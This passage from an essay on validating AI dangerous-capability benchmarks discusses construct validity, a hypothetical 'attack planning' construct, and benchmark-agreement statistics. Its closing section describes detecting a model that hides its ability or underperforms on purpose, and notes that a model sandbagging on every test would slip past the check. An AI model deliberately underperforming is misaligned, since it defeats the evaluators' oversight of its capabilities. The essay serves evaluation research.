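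His example is reasoning, which psychologists usually place in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. To apply it to language models, researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for each ability, and check whether the abilities correlate as expected. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.

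Some studies have found models that do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. These results alone don't show whether the tests are faulty or the theory is wrong about language models, which may be organised quite differently from people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their developers have only begun to validate them properly. That is sensible, but researchers who always revise either the test or the theory can defend any nomological network against any result. They need to write down beforehand which results would make them give up the construct.

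Freiesleben prefers this approach to that of Borsboom and his colleagues because he thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers. He considers it too restrictive to say that only real attributes can be measured, because then nobody could use benchmarks to measure capabilities. He answers the complaint that correlations are never enough by arguing that a real cause would at least produce them, so a network that doesn't fit the data fails on either view.

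Freiesleben and Kane disagree less than the title of Freiesleben's paper suggests. According to Freiesleben, Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben in turn accepts that his own account would need help from Kane's tradition to address the legal or ethical implications of scores. Deployment gates raise those implications, so a nomological network can support one part of the argument for a gate but cannot replace the argument.

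### A network for attack planning

Suppose evaluators want to measure "attack planning", the ability to put the steps of an attack in a workable order, foresee obstacles and adapt when something goes wrong. Judges applying the US employment guidelines would probably call this a general trait, for which content evidence is not enough. Evaluators could test the network sketched in the table by giving all the measures to the same models, after removing the models' safety training and filters.

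| Other measure | Expected relation to attack-planning scores | Result that would count against the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Attack planning in a different format, such as choosing the next move in a simulation | Strong | The two formats rank the models differently |
| Harmless planning with similar demands, such as supplying an expedition as conditions change | Strong | Good expedition planners do no better than poor ones |
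| Factual knowledge of the field | Moderate, since a planner needs facts but also has to use them | Scores follow knowledge more closely than they follow planning |
| Polish of the writing | Weak | Fluent but unworkable plans score well |
| Tendency to refuse requests | None | Models that still refuse often get low scores |

No single failure in the table would be decisive, but the third would be hard to explain away. If scores on a factual quiz predict the planning scores and scores on other planning exercises do not, the planning scores measure something other than planning.

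Evaluators can also change one feature of a plan at a time. They could swap two steps in a workable plan so that it would fail, without altering the style, and the score should drop. They could also rewrite a good plan in clumsy prose, and the score should stay the same. Such experiments are better evidence than correlations are that the quality of the plan causes the score, which is close to the condition that Borsboom and his co-authors set. But they test only the grading, not whether the model shows its full ability.

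Correlations between AI models are especially hard to interpret because a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most things. If each of two measures has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, the two will correlate 0.64 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then look like strong support for a planning ability. With general ability held constant, however, only this much is left:

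(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17

So the agreement expected in the first two rows of the table should remain after evaluators control for general ability. If it disappears, the models may still be dangerous planners, but the planning tests add little to an ordinary capability index.

### What researchers found in existing benchmarks

Many language model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 of them. According to Branford and Kraft's summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or none, and a little under half gave neither a rationale nor data to show that they measured it. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review doesn't quite establish this, because an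 unvalidated test may still measure what it is meant to, but people who rely on its scores have no published grounds for believing that it does.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for construct evidence in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 meant to measure safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They grouped the benchmarks by concept and set aside eight, four because they no longer separated the models and four because the results depended too much on how the models formatted their answers. They then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same concept should produce similar rankings and agree more with each other than with benchmarks for different concepts.

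Scores on benchmarks for the same capability tended to correlate, but a reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly, and some correlations for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-back answers were right, once using a single ability score for each AI model across both benchmarks and once using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictions rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate scores hardly improve the predictions, the two benchmarks can be treated as measuring one ability.

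| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both on the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark are thus no easier to tell apart than two reasoning benchmarks. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Models that refuse dangerous requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often (over-refusal), so a model that scores well on benchmarks of dangerous requests tends to score badly on benchmarks of over-refusal.

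Sharing a format often predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. Desai and colleagues distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. In a regression on how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept 0.138. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

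BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may largely measure reasoning when scored for accuracy. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model.

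Weak agreement between tests of a safety concept doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because the concept may have several independent parts. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge look inseparable even if they differ. They also included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so the study provides no direct evidence about cyber ranges or multi-day research projects, although evaluators have the same reasons to check those for effects of format.

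### From agreement to an unseen outcome

Suppose the tests for attack planning passed every check in the network. Whether this would support a conclusion about real attacks depends on something the checks do not cover. In the simplest case, one ability affects two tests and the outcome, and nothing else connects them. Let a be the correlation of each test with the ability, and b the correlation of the ability with the outcome. Then:

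correlation between the two tests = a × a

correlation between either test and the outcome = a × b

If the tests correlate 0.64 with each other, then a, each test's correlation with the construct, is 0.8. If b, the construct's correlation with the outcome, is 0.75, each test correlates 0.6 with the outcome. If b is zero, neither test correlates with the outcome, but they still correlate 0.64 with each other. More tests would improve the estimate of a, but b can't be estimated from test data alone.

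Evaluators have to get b from knowledge of how the ability produces the outcome. Kane gives the example of measuring authoritarianism by a manager's liking for the colour green, which would be absurd unless a well-supported theory connected the two. He notes that astronomers do use colour to infer a star's temperature, which nobody has measured with a thermometer. The inference is sound because physicists have tested how colour changes with heat in laboratory objects and have good reason to think the same laws hold in stars. The chemists who measured phlogiston also had evidence, but they were wrong about what happens when something burns.

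Computer intrusion is fairly close to the case of the star. People understand how a working exploit gives an attacker control of a machine, and can check each step on a copy of the real system. They know less about how the defenders' skill changes the result. In medicine, studies of hospital deaths suggest that doctors' knowledge affects whether patients live, at least among doctors who have passed their exams.

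Attack planning is a much weaker case. A hopeless plan will presumably fail, but a good plan may make little difference if the main obstacle is laboratory work. An inability claim also assumes that an attack depends on the model's planning, but an attacker can do the planning and still get valuable help from the model with another step. Perfect agreement among planning tests would not resolve this problem.

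Agreement between tests can also mislead when they share something besides the ability. Suppose ability accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in each score and a common format for 39 per cent. The two tests again correlate at 0.64, but each has a correlation of only 0.5 with the ability. With b at 0.75, each test's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.6 to about 0.38. Evaluators can detect this by giving one test in an unrelated format, which should lower the correlation between the tests to 0.25. For this reason, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended in 1959 measuring each of several traits by each of several methods. Desai and colleagues adapted their design.

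Shared training data are harder to deal with. If some models were trained on text containing the answers to two tests, they will do well on both, whatever the format. Using unpublished questions helps. Models from the same developer also tend to be similar, so the 53 models in the benchmark study, from 31 families, provide less evidence than 53 unrelated models would.

Agreement between tests is least reassuring when they all have the same weakness in elicitation, because that weakness lowers all the scores. Neither changing the questions or format nor allowing extra attempts will reveal this.

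However, a network can sometimes show that a low score is not credible. Suppose that among earlier models, scores on harmless planning and attack planning correlate at 0.8. A new model scores two standard deviations above average on harmless planning, so its expected score on attack planning is 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.6. If its attack planning score is only average, it falls short of the expected score by about 2.7 times the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, fewer than one model in 200 would fall that far short by chance.

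The developer should then find the reason for the low score before accepting it as evidence of inability. The model may be refusing or hiding its ability, or the developer may have removed the relevant knowledge from the training data, in which case the low score could be right. This check needs no outcome data, and it addresses the error that matters most in a test where a low score clears the model. But it works only if the model does its best on the harmless exercises, so it would miss a model that underperformed on those as well.
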